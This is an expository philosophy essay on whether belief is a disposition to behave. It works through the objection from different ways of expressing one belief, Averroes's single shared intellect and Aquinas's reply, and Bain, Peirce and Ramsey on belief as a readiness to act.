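# Whether belief is a behavioural disposition, and the objection from different ways of expressing the same belief

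## What it means to say that belief is a disposition

In philosophy and cognitive science, to believe something is to take it to be the case. Some beliefs concern God or politics, but most are mundane, such as the belief that one has a head or that there is a mug on the desk. Philosophers disagree about what belief consists in. One view is that it is a disposition to behave in certain ways, much as salt's solubility is a disposition to dissolve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) names R. B. Braithwaite and Ruth Barcan Marcus as prominent twentieth-century defenders of this view. One of several objections to it starts from the fact that speakers of different languages express the same belief with quite different movements.

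Three people live in a town where the council has closed the bridge for repairs. One speaks Portuguese, one Mandarin, and one uses a sign language, and none of them knows the others' languages. All three believe that the bridge is closed. If a friend asks how to get across, the Portuguese speaker says *a ponte está fechada*, the Mandarin speaker says *qiáo fēng le*, and the signer answers with her hands and face.

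### Belief, content and the sleeping believer

People often say "I believe that..." to signal either a faith-like conviction or uncertainty, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out. Philosophers use "belief" without implying either, so the everyday verb is a poor guide to what they mean.

The content of a belief is what the person believes, as distinct from the sentence used to express it. On the standard view, "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express one proposition, which an English speaker and a German speaker can both believe. People can also take other attitudes to a content. For example, a ferryman may hope that the bridge is closed, and a driver may doubt it. In these terms, the three people by the river share a belief because they believe the same content. This doesn't yet explain what about the Portuguese speaker gives her belief that content rather than another.

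At three in the morning, when all of them are asleep, none of them is thinking about the bridge or doing anything about it, but they still believe that it is closed. Nobody would say that they lost the belief when they fell asleep and regained it when they woke.

Philosophers call a belief occurrent while its content is at the front of the believer's mind, and standing, or dispositional, the rest of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Harry, who believes that plaid ties are hideous but rarely thinks about it. It compares such beliefs to the fact that Corina runs a six-minute mile. This is true even while she sleeps, because she would run one under certain conditions. The first reason for calling belief a disposition is that it too persists when nothing relevant is happening.

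Some beliefs have never been occurrent. Someone who knows that there are eight planets also believes that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on, but has almost certainly never had most of those thoughts.

These cases make it very hard to hold that a belief is an event, but they do not show that it is a disposition. Records in memory also persist overnight, so a philosopher who thinks of beliefs as such records can accept the whole distinction, calling a belief occurrent while its record is in use and standing while it is not. The dispute is over whether a standing belief is anything more than the disposition. A strict dispositional view also has the odd consequence that the thought "the bridge is closed", as it passes through someone's mind, is a manifestation of a belief rather than a belief.

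### Triggers, manifestations and "other things being equal"

Something has a disposition if a certain result would follow, or be likely, under certain conditions. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2002) uses the example of salt, which is disposed to dissolve in water. Putting the salt in water is the trigger, and its dissolving is the manifestation. The salt is soluble even while it sits in the cupboard. Gilbert Ryle (1949) makes the same point about glass in *The Concept of Mind*, which influenced much later work on the subject. Glass can be brittle without ever breaking.

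This suggests a simple definition, with *x* for the object, *C* for the trigger and *M* for the manifestation:

*x* is disposed to do *M* in *C* if and only if *x* would do *M* if *C* came about.

Ryle accepted something like this definition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), which also collects counterexamples to it. A fragile glass packed in padding would survive a blow, though it seems as fragile as ever. Some philosophers reply that the packed glass is disposed to break only when struck without the padding, but they have not persuaded everyone. Something can also meet the definition without having the disposition. A dead electrical wire could be attached to a device that senses an approaching conductor and instantly makes the wire live. The wire would conduct if touched, so it meets the definition, but it is dead before the touch.

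Both failures have counterparts in belief. A woman who believes that the bridge is closed may say nothing because she has lost her voice. A man with no view on the matter may look out of the window when a neighbour asks him, see the barriers and answer that it is closed. It was true all along that he would give this answer if asked, but he did not believe that the bridge was closed until the question prompted him to look.

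The usual way to handle cases like the padded glass is to add the clause "other things being equal". Salt dissolves in water, other things being equal, and they are not equal if the water is already saturated. But it is hard to say what the clause covers. If it covers anything that might prevent the result, the claim means only that salt will dissolve unless it doesn't, which is also true of sand.

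Schwitzgebel is not much worried by the lack of a complete list of conditions. Traffic in Los Angeles slows down at around five on weekdays, unless it is a holiday, a foreign power is attacking the city, and so on, and people accept this generalisation without listing every exception. He treats belief the same way. In his example, Joe believes that there is beer in his fridge, and will agree when someone says so if he hears the remark, understands the language, is physically able to reply and has not decided to lie. When one of these conditions fails, Joe has an excuse, and his failure to agree does not count against his believing. Schwitzgebel offers no firm rule for telling excuses from real counter-evidence. People roughly go by whether the lapse belongs to a narrow range of circumstances or whether they should expect many others like it.

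This seems right as a description of how people judge. But the facts that excuse salt's failure to dissolve are all chemical, while some of those that excuse Joe's failure to show his belief are further facts about his mind, such as that he intends to deceive or doesn't understand the question. Schwitzgebel can allow this because he is not trying to define belief in non-mental terms. Anyone who is trying to do that cannot simply use the same list of excuses.

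### One manifestation or many

Solubility in water has one kind of trigger and one kind of manifestation. Ryle called such dispositions single-track, and thought philosophers were wrong to expect every disposition to be like this. Hardness is not single-track, because a hard object resists deformation, makes a sharp sound when struck, hurts anyone who walks into it and makes a rubber ball bounce. Human character traits show themselves in endlessly many ways. Ryle remarks that Jane Austen had to follow the actions, words, thoughts and feelings of the heroine of *Pride and Prejudice* through a thousand situations to show her particular kind of pride.

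He put belief in the same class. A man who believes that the earth is round does not keep repeating it to himself, and if he did, that alone would not convince anybody that he believed it. The signer's belief that the bridge is closed might include tendencies to tell people so if they ask, leave earlier for work, take the long way round, show surprise if a bus comes across, and conclude that the bakery on the far bank is losing customers this week. She could lack any one of these tendencies and still have the belief.

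What makes the items on such a mixed list manifestations of one disposition? Most metaphysicians accept that many-track dispositions exist (E. J. Lowe is an exception), and their neatest example is electric charge. The force on a charged particle varies with its distance from another charge, but a single equation gives the force at every distance. Nobody has such an equation for belief. The usual substitute is the phrase "acting as though the bridge were closed", which picks out the right items but does so by mentioning the content of the belief, one of the things that needed explaining.

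### Movements and actions

In this debate, "behaviour" can mean either movement or action. A movement is a change in the body described physically, such as an arm going up. An action is the same event described by what the agent does. Someone who raises an arm might be greeting a friend in the street or bidding four hundred pounds for a clock in a saleroom, though a film showing only the arm would look the same in both cases.

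A person's arm can go up without the person acting, as when a muscle spasms or somebody else lifts the wrist (Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science). Jennifer Hornsby, in *Arm Raising and Arm Rising* (1980), says that my arm's rising is necessary but not sufficient for my having raised it. Wittgenstein had asked what is left over if one subtracts the arm's going up from the raising of it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats his question as the classic way of asking what an action is.

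Ryle thought that a disposition, rather than a hidden act of meaning or willing, distinguishes a skilled action from an accidental one that looks the same. A clown trips and tumbles just as a clumsy man does, but on purpose and after much rehearsal. The audience admires the visible tumble as the exercise of a skill, and a skill is a disposition, not an event, whether hidden or open. Ryle compares this to saying that one bird is flying south and another is migrating. The two descriptions report no physiological difference between the birds, though they differ greatly in their biological meaning.

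The same action can also be performed through different movements. A bidder can bid by raising an arm, nodding, or murmuring into a telephone, and the three people in the river town can each warn a cyclist about the bridge in a different way. So the claim that believers are disposed to behave in certain ways could be about movements or about actions. A camera can record movements, but describing an event as a warning already implies something about what the agent is trying to do.

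### Three claims about belief and behaviour

People who connect belief with behaviour may have any of three claims in mind, and they often pass from one to another without noticing.

The weakest claim is that behaviour is evidence of belief. Ryle describes a skater who insists that the ice will hold but keeps to the edge of the pond and calls his children away from the middle. His behaviour shows that he has doubts. Hardly any philosophers deny this claim, but it doesn't settle what belief is. A doctor can treat spots as evidence of measles without thinking that measles consists in spots.

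A stronger claim is that belief depends on dispositions to behave, so that nothing without such dispositions could believe anything. On this view, belief might also require something else, such as an inner record of some kind. Galen Strawson challenged the claim by imagining a species of "weather watchers", who have beliefs and desires about the weather but are by nature incapable of acting on them. If such creatures are possible, then belief does not depend on dispositions to behave, though behaviour may still be useful evidence of belief in humans.

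The behavioural analysis, on which believing something is only being disposed to behave in certain ways, goes further than either.

Rudolfo, an imaginary alien from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, helps to separate the three views. He settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. His behavioural dispositions are normal by human standards, but nobody knows what is inside his head. If behaviour is only evidence of belief, his work as a lawyer is excellent evidence that he believes tax returns are due in April, but a look inside his head might still show that he doesn't. If belief depends on dispositions to behave, he has met one requirement for having that belief, and there may be others. On the behavioural analysis, his dispositions are enough for him to have the belief, whatever is inside his head.

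These claims are easy to confuse, as Stephen Mumford's encyclopedia entry *Dispositions* (1998) shows. Mumford writes that many mental ascriptions carry dispositional implications, and gives the example that to have a belief is to be disposed to behave appropriately in certain circumstances. The dependence claim is only that a belief implies a disposition. Read strictly, his example equates having the belief with having the disposition, which is the whole behavioural analysis. Mumford may well have meant only the weaker claim. But even together, arguments for the weaker claims do not establish the analysis, which needs a separate argument that belief requires nothing besides the dispositions.

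The behavioural analysis is also narrower than the idea that belief is a disposition. Schwitzgebel holds that to believe something is just to have certain dispositions, but he includes dispositions to feel surprise and to draw conclusions silently, so he does not hold the behavioural analysis. It is uncertain whether Ryle held it, because he lists inferring and imagining among the things that someone who believes the earth is round does, and a person can do both without moving.

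### Two questions for any account

Any account of belief has to say what makes it true that someone believes something, and what makes it true that two people believe the same thing. These questions are different from the question of how we find out what people believe. The people round the pond can tell what the skater believes without having a theory of what his believing it consists in.

On the behavioural analysis, what a belief is determines what it takes for two people to share it. If the Portuguese speaker's belief is only a set of dispositions to behave, then the Mandarin speaker shares it only by having the same set, or one that counts as the same by some standard that defenders of the analysis must supply. If belief involves something else as well, that may be what the two speakers have in common.

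It may not be clear-cut whether two people share a belief. Suppose that Ani and Sanjay both believe that salmon are fish, but only Ani believes that whales are fish too. Atomists about content say that the two have exactly the same belief about salmon. Holists say that the content of each belief depends on many others, so Ani and Sanjay believe slightly different things about salmon, and two people rarely believe exactly the same thing. The same difficulty could arise in the river example if one of the three thought "closed" meant closed to cars and another thought that nobody could cross even on foot. Suppose, then, that all three believe that there are barriers at both ends, that nobody may cross by any means, and that the repairs will last until spring. They still differ in how they would tell somebody.

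## Averroes on bodily powers and shared thought

Differences between people's bodies were a problem for theories of shared thought long before anyone analysed belief as a tendency to act. The philosopher Averroes, or Ibn Rushd (1126–1198), a judge and physician from Cordova in Muslim Spain, asked how a teacher and a pupil can have the same thing in mind. He wrote commentaries on nearly everything by Aristotle, including three on *On the Soul*, a treatise on living things and their powers. The fullest of the three, the Long Commentary, dates from shortly before 1186, according to Bertolacci (2023). The Arabic is almost wholly lost, but the work survives in a Latin translation that scholars usually ascribe to Michael Scot. In it Averroes holds that the brain does much of our thinking, but that people grasp general concepts through a single intellect, which has no body and which all human beings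 share.

### What the brain does

Suppose the Portuguese speaker walks down to the river and sees the barriers. On Averroes's account, their colour acts on the lit air and then on her passive eye, making each of them in a way like itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ibn Rushd [Averroes]* adds that Averroes, when he is being most careful, treats all five sense organs as only channels to one principle of sensation, the common sense. The common sense brings the red of the barriers together with the noise of the drills, and she is not aware that she is perceiving anything until this stage. Averroes kept the traditional view that the common sense is seated in the heart, but conceded that it ends in the brain.

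According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arabic and Islamic Psychology and Philosophy of Mind*, Averroes followed the Greek physician Galen rather than Aristotle in giving three further powers their own places in the brain: imagination at the front, the cogitative power in the middle and memory at the rear. He thought that a good memory depends on dryness at the front and back of the brain, and that moisture there prevents images from lasting.

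Averroes explained the separate roles of these powers most fully in an earlier summary of Aristotle's short treatises on sensation, memory and sleep, and the Long Commentary keeps the same three. Imagination lets the woman picture the barriers that evening, when they are no longer in front of her. It is always active, and even in sleep it passes from one image to the next, which is how Averroes explains dreams.

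The cogitative power distinguishes and combines what images contain. Deborah Black, in *Contextualizing Premodern Philosophy* (2023), reports Averroes's example of a painter making a portrait of a man called Zayd. The image is Zayd's outward appearance, everything the painter could describe. The "intention" is the individual portrayed, Zayd himself; the term here does not mean a purpose. Averroes compares the image to the rind of a fruit and the intention to its core, and says that the cogitative power separates them. It can also combine such materials in new ways. Someone who has never seen an elephant can form an accurate picture of one from a description, because the cogitative power assembles it from things the person has seen.

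Memory stores the intentions. When the woman later tries to recall which bridge it was, her cogitative power joins the stored intention to an image again, so recollection needs all three powers.

In the Long Commentary Averroes applies this to a soldier who sees a beacon and takes it to mean that the enemy is coming. The cogitative power presents the absent enemy to him as if he were sensing it, on the model of similar things he has sensed before. Averroes adds that people need this power only while the thing is absent. Black finds that hard to reconcile with the portrait example. If only the cogitative power can reach the core of an image, a man should not be able to recognise Zayd by sight alone, even when Zayd is standing in front of him. She doesn't think this problem has a wholly satisfactory solution.

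### Why there is one intellect for everybody

An image still represents an individual thing, however far the brain refines it. A mason who has worked on forty arches may remember every one of them, but his knowledge of what an arch is also applies to arches he has never seen. Averroes thinks this knowledge requires two further powers. The agent intellect "illuminates" the contents of the mason's images and makes them universal, and the material intellect thinks these universal concepts by receiving them. Averroes calls this second intellect material because it can take on any concept, much as matter can take on any form, though it is not itself made of matter.

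Averroes's reason for denying the intellect a body comes from Aristotle. If the pupil of the eye had a colour of its own, it would interfere with seeing other colours. Likewise, an intellect that can understand every kind of body must not have the nature of any of them. In the Middle Commentary, another of his works on *On the Soul*, Averroes says that an intellect mixed with something bodily would either be unable to receive some forms or would distort them. The argument is not strong by modern standards, because a thing can represent a quality while having qualities of its own, as the word "red" does when printed in black ink. But it had great authority at the time, and Averroes's fiercest critic accepted its conclusion that the intellect has no bodily organ.

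It left Averroes with three claims that cannot all be true, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets them out:

- Human beings think abstractly.
- Nothing bodily can think abstractly.
- Human beings are bodily.

Averroes tried several solutions to this problem. According to Richard Taylor (2004), in *Separate Material Intellect in Averroes' Mature Philosophy*, the Short Commentary of about 1158–60 treats the material intellect as a disposition of a person's images to receive universal concepts. The Middle Commentary makes it an immaterial disposition of each human being, which the agent intellect brings about and which doesn't mix with the body. In the Long Commentary it is a single eternal substance for the whole species rather than anyone's disposition. Scholars disagree about whether the Middle Commentary came before the Long Commentary or after a first draft of it. Averroes had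 once called the idea of a shared intellect repulsive, and when he accepted it he remarked that he had not found it in anyone before him.

Even if abstract thought needs a bodiless intellect, each person might have his own, so Averroes gives two arguments that everyone shares one. The first is that only individual bodies could make these intellects many, and an intellect made separate by a body would receive only individual forms. The mason could then think of each of his forty arches, but not of arches in general. The second argument is about teaching.

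### The teacher and the pupil

When a mason has successfully taught an apprentice what an arch is, both understand it. Averroes asks whether what they understand is one thing or two.

Suppose the thing the mason and the apprentice understand is one in every way. Then the apprentice would have known what an arch is as soon as the mason did, and nobody would need a lesson. Suppose instead that there are two things of the same kind, one in each person. Averroes thinks this leads to a regress. Two things of one kind have something in common, and to understand what they have in common there must be a further thing understood. If there are separate copies of that too, the same question arises about them, and so on without end.

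He adds that if the teacher's knowledge and the pupil's were two separate things, the first would have to produce the second as one fire lights another, which he thinks is impossible. He says Plato described learning as a kind of recollection in order to explain how teacher and pupil can know the same thing.

*Blind Man, Mirror, and Fire*, a study of Aquinas, Avicenna and Averroes, reconstructs the part about teaching in four premises. If a concept in the intellect could be individual, it would be one member of a natural kind, as this fire is one fire among others. If concepts were like that, no two of them could share a content. If no two could share a content, teaching would be impossible. But teaching is possible, so concepts are not individual. The argument depends most on the second premise, which is also the easiest to doubt, because two copies of a book are separate objects with the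 same content. Averroes would presumably ask what makes their content the same, and the regress is his reason for thinking that no further pair of copies could explain it.

His own solution is that the thing understood is one in one respect and many in another, because it depends on two "subjects". The first is the single material intellect, in which the concept exists as something understood. The second is the images, which differ from person to person and make the concept true by tying it to things in the world. The mason and his apprentice therefore share the concept of an arch, though the mason's images come from forty arches and the apprentice's from two.

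The same question applies to the Portuguese speaker and the signer. They have separate brains and have seen the river from different places, so whatever they share cannot be an image, and Averroes looks for it outside the body. The modern objection to behavioural analyses also concerns what two such people have in common, but it starts from differences in their movements, whereas Averroes starts from differences in what has gone on inside them. Language plays no part in his argument.

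Averroes is also talking about universal concepts, whereas the three people in the river town have a belief about a particular bridge. On his theory, it seems, they would share the concepts of a bridge and of being closed, but each would use their own images to think of that bridge. We would still need to explain why these different images are all of the same bridge. The natural explanation is that they all came from the bridge itself.

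### How a shared thought can be mine

If one intellect does all the abstract thinking, it is not obvious that the mason thinks at all. Averroes's answer relies on Aristotle's remark that the soul never thinks without an image. The material intellect needs the images of living people to operate, and even to exist. He can call it eternal only because he believes there have always been human beings. So when the mason calls up an image of an arch and this sets off the thought of what an arch is, the thought is his, and the two shared intellects count, in an extended sense, as parts of his soul. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the first developed statement of the extended-mind thesis, the view that a creature's cognitive system can reach beyond its own organism. Averroes's answer also resolves the three claims by distinguishing the mason as an organism, who is bodily and does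 not think abstractly, from the mason together with the shared intellects, who thinks abstractly and is not wholly bodily.

This conflates two reasons for calling a thought mine, that my images set it off and that I control my images. My images can set off a thought without my controlling them, because on Averroes's own account imagination wanders ceaselessly. The mason may picture an arch as he falls asleep, without meaning to. If control is what matters, the thought that image sets off is hardly his. Black suggests that whatever control people have over their images comes from the cogitative power. In that case, abstract thoughts would belong to somebody largely because of this power, which is located in the middle of the brain.

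### Aquinas's objection

Many of Averroes's Latin readers thought the theory absurd. John Duns Scotus called it a fantastic conception that Averroes himself could not have understood. The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas made the most careful attack in *De unitate intellectus contra Averroistas*. He starts from the claim that "this man understands", which he thinks nobody can deny, since people would never have asked about the intellect if they did not understand things. A theory of the intellect must therefore explain how understanding can be the act of this particular man, and he argues that images cannot explain this.

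According to Averroes, the mason's images supply the forms that the separate intellect receives. Aquinas objects that this puts the mason in the position of a wall whose colour somebody sees. The colour affects the viewer's sight, but the wall does not see anything. In the same way, the intellect would understand the mason's images, but the mason would understand nothing. Aquinas also compares the theory to a man in front of a mirror. The mirror represents him, but nobody concludes that he is doing the representing.

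Aquinas also argues that if you and I thought of a stone at the same moment using one intellect, there would be only one act of understanding. In the same way, there would be only one act of seeing if all human beings looked at something through a single eye. Our images would not make two acts of understanding, because they come before the act and are not part of it. He thinks the same goes for the will, which belongs to the intellect. If there were one intellect, there would be one will, and it would make no sense to praise one person and blame another.

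He also turns the argument from teaching against the theory of a shared intellect, which was supposed to make teaching possible. A pupil learns only what the teacher already knows. If they share an intellect that keeps what it has received, that intellect already has the concept of an arch before the apprentice's first lesson. It then has nothing left to acquire, so the theory seems to leave no room for learning.

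Averroes has an answer to this last point. Before the lesson, the concept is already in the shared intellect, but the apprentice's images are not in good enough order to connect him with that intellect. The mason points at real arches, draws them, and corrects what the apprentice imagines. Learning changes the images, which differ from person to person, and this fits what Averroes says about the two subjects. It also allows the mason to know something that the apprentice does not. Aquinas knew of such a reply and rejected it, because he held that knowledge is a lasting condition of the intellect, not a skill in connecting oneself with one.

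The wall comparison is harder to answer. Averroes could say that it is unfair, since a wall does not control who looks at it, while the mason directs his own imagination and so directs what the intellect thinks about. Whether this is enough depends on whether people use the intellect or it uses them. Aquinas himself concedes that when many men use one stone-throwing machine, there are still many throwers. If people use the shared intellect in the same way, there can be many thinkers with one intellect. But Aquinas denies that the intellect could be anyone's instrument, because it is the chief thing in a human being and uses everything else. If there were only one intellect, he argues, it would be the single thinker and the rest of us would be its tools. Averroes therefore has to show that calling up an image is enough to make someone the user of an intellect. Ordinary speech seems to favour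 Aquinas, since we say that a man who orders a meal has brought about the cooking, but not that he has cooked. The extended conception of a human being is a reply only for those willing to count the shared intellect as part of each person, much as if the cook were part of the customer.

### What Aquinas puts in its place

Aquinas still has to explain what teacher and pupil share. He says that the thing understood is the nature of the stone, out in the world, and not a form in anyone's intellect. The form, which he calls an intelligible species, is what a person understands the stone *by*, just as the form in a person's sight is what the person sees by, not what the person sees. Teacher and pupil have different intellects with different species in them, but they understand the same thing. Each species represents the stone's universal nature because it leaves out everything peculiar to any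 particular stone, much as sight takes in the colour of honey without its taste.

Aquinas also avoids the regress this way. Averroes assumes that what people understand is an item inside the intellect, so that two intellects would contain two things understood. Aquinas objects that, if this were right, there would be only one intellect in the universe, shared by human beings, angels and God.

He agrees with Averroes that a teacher does not produce knowledge in a pupil the way fire heats water. He compares the teacher to a physician, who only assists the patient's own nature in restoring health. Likewise, the apprentice has his own intellect and a grasp of the first principles, and the mason leads him through steps he could have taken by himself.

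On Aquinas's view, two people can share a content without having any part in common, bodily or otherwise, as long as each has an inner form that represents the same thing. This account is simpler than Averroes's, but it relies heavily on the notion of representation. Aquinas's explanation of that notion assumes that natures exist in things and that an intellect can extract them.

### Opinion and assent

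Understanding what an arch is does not amount to believing anything. Arabic philosophy distinguishes conception (*taṣawwur*) from assent (*taṣdīq*, which Latin translators often rendered as *fides*, "faith"). Averroes says that logic guides the mind towards conceiving essences and assenting to propositions. The signer conceives what a bridge is, and she assents to the proposition that the bridge is closed. Assent is Averroes's closest term for taking something to be the case.

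Averroes has most to say about how people come to assent. In his logic, the five kinds of argument have the same forms but differ in their premises. Demonstrations start from necessary premises and lead to certainty, while dialectical arguments start from generally accepted premises and only come close to certainty. The reasoning of jurists yields no more than opinion (*ẓann*). He sorts assent by the grounds that produce it. Someone who analyses belief as a tendency to act would look instead at what follows from assent.

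Averroes discusses opinion in his psychology at the point where Aristotle, in *On the Soul* III.3, distinguishes it from imagination. Black reports that in the Short Commentary, Averroes observes that people can imagine goat-stags and ghouls whenever they like, without supposing that they exist. People cannot form opinions at will, because an opinion by its nature comes with assent, and to assent to something is to believe that it really is so.

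In the Long Commentary, Averroes discusses Aristotle's remark that an opinion about something frightening affects us at once, while imagining it leaves us like people looking at a painting. He changes the point considerably by taking the opinion to be about a future danger, which frightens people less than a present one. Imagination presents the danger as if it were already here, so it affects people as a present danger would. Someone who vividly imagines a flood may then be more frightened than someone who is convinced that one will come next month. If so, a strong reaction does not reliably show whether someone believes a thing or only imagines it.

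Averroes does not assign assent to a particular power in any of these passages. In III.3 of the Long Commentary he does not even say whether Aristotle's remarks about imagination also apply to cogitation and memory. Both obvious answers are awkward on his theory. If the shared intellect assented, it would have to accept and reject the same proposition whenever two people disagreed. If a power in the brain assented, nobody could assent to a truth about all triangles, since those powers deal only with individual things. He could have divided assent between them, with the brain assenting to claims about a particular bridge and the intellect to claims about bridges in general, but the intellect would still have to accept and reject the same general claim when people disagreed about it.

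It would therefore be a stretch to credit Averroes with the view that believing is the work of the bodily powers, which he never states. Talk of bodily powers fits his account of how people picture, recognise and remember individual things, and of how images help make a thought somebody's own, but not his account of universal concepts.

The texts also do not support calling Averroes a behaviourist. His bodily powers are faculties that process images, not tendencies to behave. In the two earlier commentaries, he does call the material intellect a "disposition" to receive concepts. But that disposition manifests in acts of understanding, and someone can understand what an arch is while sitting still.

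## The case for analysing belief as a tendency to act

Averroes distinguished conceiving a thing from assenting to it. A novelist can imagine that the bridge is closed, and a lawyer can suppose it for the sake of argument, without either believing it. The signer does believe it, though all three have the same content in mind. The distinction does not explain what assent adds. In the nineteenth century, the Scottish philosopher Alexander Bain looked for the answer in what belief leads people to do.

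### Belief as a feeling

The best-known answer before Bain was David Hume's view that the believer has a certain feeling the others lack. As the philosopher Hacker explains in *Of the Ontology of Belief*, Hume reasoned that the difference can't lie in what people think, because one person can believe exactly what another doubts. It also can't be something people add at will, because then they could believe whatever they liked. He concluded that it must be a feeling, which he called force, vivacity, solidity, firmness and steadiness, though he admitted that he could not explain it perfectly.

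Bertrand Russell still held a view of this kind in *The Analysis of Mind* (1921). He distinguished memory, expectation and bare assent, and took each to be a feeling or complex of sensations attached to the content believed. On his view, an account that mentioned only conduct would leave out the believing itself. But he did not claim to be able to analyse these sensations, so he left the most important term in his account unexplained.

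Hacker gives three objections to the feeling theory. People hold beliefs for years without thinking of them, so a belief can't be a feeling that comes and goes with the thought. People also find out what others believe from what they say and do, without first establishing that they have some indefinable feeling. And children learn to say "I believe" by first learning to assert things and then adding the phrase when the evidence leaves room for doubt, not by being taught to notice a feeling.

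A defender of the theory could answer the first of these points by saying that a belief is a disposition to have the feeling. This would explain how people can have beliefs while asleep, but not how anyone learns the word "belief" or knows what other people believe.

### Bain's thirsty animals

In *The Emotions and the Will* (1859, revised 1865), Bain claimed that belief "has no meaning, except in reference to our actions". He begins with an action that needs no belief. A thirsty man with water at his lips drinks, and the relief keeps him drinking whether or not he expects anything. Lifting a cup or running to a brook relieves no thirst, so something else has to sustain these intermediate actions until the relief comes, and Bain calls it belief. A stag that runs to a glistening surface as energetically as it would drink believes that the surface is connected with relief from its thirst.

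On Bain's account, belief comes in degrees. A young animal that has met water only a few times pursues it less vigorously than an experienced one and gets less comfort from seeing it. Bain judges the strength of the animal's belief by both the vigour of its pursuit and the comfort it feels before drinking, but only the vigour is behaviour.

He also uses action to separate belief from mere association. Readers of the New Testament can hardly hear "Diana of the Ephesians" without thinking of the word "great", but they don't believe she was great. Disbelief, however, is the same state of mind as belief. A traveller at a fork who believes that the left-hand road leads home, and disbelieves that the right-hand one does, is equally settled about both. The real opposite of belief is doubt, which keeps the traveller standing at the fork.

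People also believe many things that they never act on, such as facts about ancient history or the circumference of the earth. Bain's answer is that they are prepared to act. Someone who says "if ever I go to America I will visit Niagara" has a real attitude even if the trip never happens. The answer works well for geography, since a sailor might one day need the earth's circumference. It works less well for the distant past, where the readiness to act is mostly a readiness to talk. A person who believes that Caesar was murdered is ready to say so, to bet on it and to correct a schoolbook, but perhaps not to do much else.

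### Peirce's habits

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce met Bain's idea at the Metaphysical Club, a discussion group in Cambridge, Massachusetts. One member, the lawyer Nicholas St John Green, kept urging the others to apply Bain's definition of belief, which Peirce remembered as "that upon which a man is prepared to act". Engel (2005) reports in *Belief as a Disposition to Act* that Peirce later called pragmatism scarcely more than a corollary of this definition.

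Peirce called belief a habit that lasts for some time and is mostly unconscious. A habit covers what someone would do on an indefinite number of future occasions, so no record of past behaviour could amount to one. But many habits are not beliefs. Peirce may always put his left leg into his trousers first, yet he probably won't think of the left leg at all when he imagines dressing. By contrast, if he believes that fire is dangerous and imagines one breaking out beside him, he also imagines jumping back. A habit he forms by imagining what he ought to do in a fire will also affect what he does in a real one.

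In 1904 he added that to believe a proposition is to have a controlled habit of acting in ways that will bring desired results only if the proposition is true. This suggests that a belief gets its content from the condition under which the habit brings those results. The Portuguese speaker takes the long way round, which gets her to work sooner only if the bridge is closed, so the content of her belief would be that the bridge is closed.

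According to Engel, Peirce did not mean this as a behavioural definition. The effects he had in mind included further conceptions and beliefs, and he thought a belief's identity depended partly on the inferences that lead to and from it. In 1898 he even said that belief has no place in pure science, because science has nothing to do with action and the propositions it accepts are at most provisional opinions. This is an odd claim, given that some scientists defend a theory for decades, but it follows if full belief means readiness to stake something vital on a proposition.

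### What the view explains

A habit persists in sleep, so the three people by the river keep their belief overnight. The view also allows creatures that cannot speak to have beliefs. Hacker points out that only language users can believe a statement or a rumour, but that small children and the higher animals can believe that things are so. Bain went further and credited belief to the humblest insect with a fixed home. That seems too generous, because an insect might return to its nest by a rigid routine that nothing it encountered could alter. Tendencies to act are common in nature, so a defender of the view has to say which of them are beliefs.

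Analysing belief as a tendency to act also explains how people can know what others believe, and why they sometimes trust conduct over words, as the people round the pond do with Ryle's skater. Bain says a tyrant might frighten him into saying once that three times four is six, but no power could make him believe it. If he acted on it, every bargain he struck would go wrong. He says rulers can dictate what people profess about religion or politics because so many of those professions never meet a practical test, whereas even the greatest despot does not interfere with how people multiply pence.

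In more awkward cases, people's behaviour doesn't match what they say they believe. Owens (2014), in *A Defence of Dispositionalism*, describes an experiment on people with insomnia, which the philosopher Stephen Stich used to argue against ordinary talk of beliefs. The experimenters gave everyone a dummy pill. Those who expected it to help took longer than usual to fall asleep, and those who expected it to make things worse fell asleep sooner. The experimenters had predicted this, reasoning that people who still lay awake after a "helpful" pill would conclude that their thoughts must be especially troubling, while the others would blame the pill. When asked, the participants talked about how troubling their thoughts had been but denied that the pill had anything to do with it.

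Stich concluded that a mind might keep two separate records, one for speech and one for everything else. If so, words and conduct may each reveal something different, and it is not obvious that conduct reveals what someone really believes while words only report it, accurately or not. Owens thinks a dispositional account handles this better than one that requires a single inner state behind both, because it can simply describe the mixed pattern. That seems right, but it leaves no yes-or-no answer to whether the person believes something, and a behavioural analysis was supposed to say what makes the answer yes.

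The failure of the feeling theory also does not show that belief is a disposition. Hacker firmly rejects both views. Something other than a tendency to act might fit the facts about animals and other minds, just as records in memory might account for the beliefs of sleepers.

### Formulas from Ramsey, Braithwaite and Ryle

The neatest short definition comes from the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey, in his half of Ramsey and Moore's symposium *Facts and Propositions* (1927). His reading of Peirce and of Russell's 1921 book first inspired the paper, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey*. He imagines a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar because of unpleasant experiences with it. We could say that the chicken believes these caterpillars to be poisonous, and mean only that it won't eat them. He suggests a general rule for this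 kind of belief:

An action is a belief that *p* if and only if the truth of *p* is necessary and sufficient for the action to be useful.

Leaving the caterpillars alone saves the chicken from harm if they are poisonous, but makes it miss a meal if they are wholesome. So the avoidance counts as a belief that they are poisonous, and the belief is true if they are.

The rule identifies the chicken's belief only loosely, because avoiding the caterpillars would be just as useful if they were digestible but had spines that stuck in the throat. Strictly, the rule implies only that the chicken believes eating them would harm it. The avoidance is also useful only to a creature that needs food and is better off alive, so the rule relies on facts about what the chicken needs.

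Ramsey did not apply the rule to every belief. He set the chicken aside to discuss beliefs that people express in words, which he took to consist of words, spoken or imagined, together with a feeling of belief. He cared about the feeling's causes and effects, and invited readers to substitute another term for "feeling" if they wished. If one person disbelieves "the bridge is open" and another believes "the bridge is not open", they have different words in mind but the same attitude, because the two states share many causes and effects. Ramsey wished he could define these shared "causal properties" more precisely. He saw that no single action always follows from a belief, and that a belief may lead to action only in particular circumstances.

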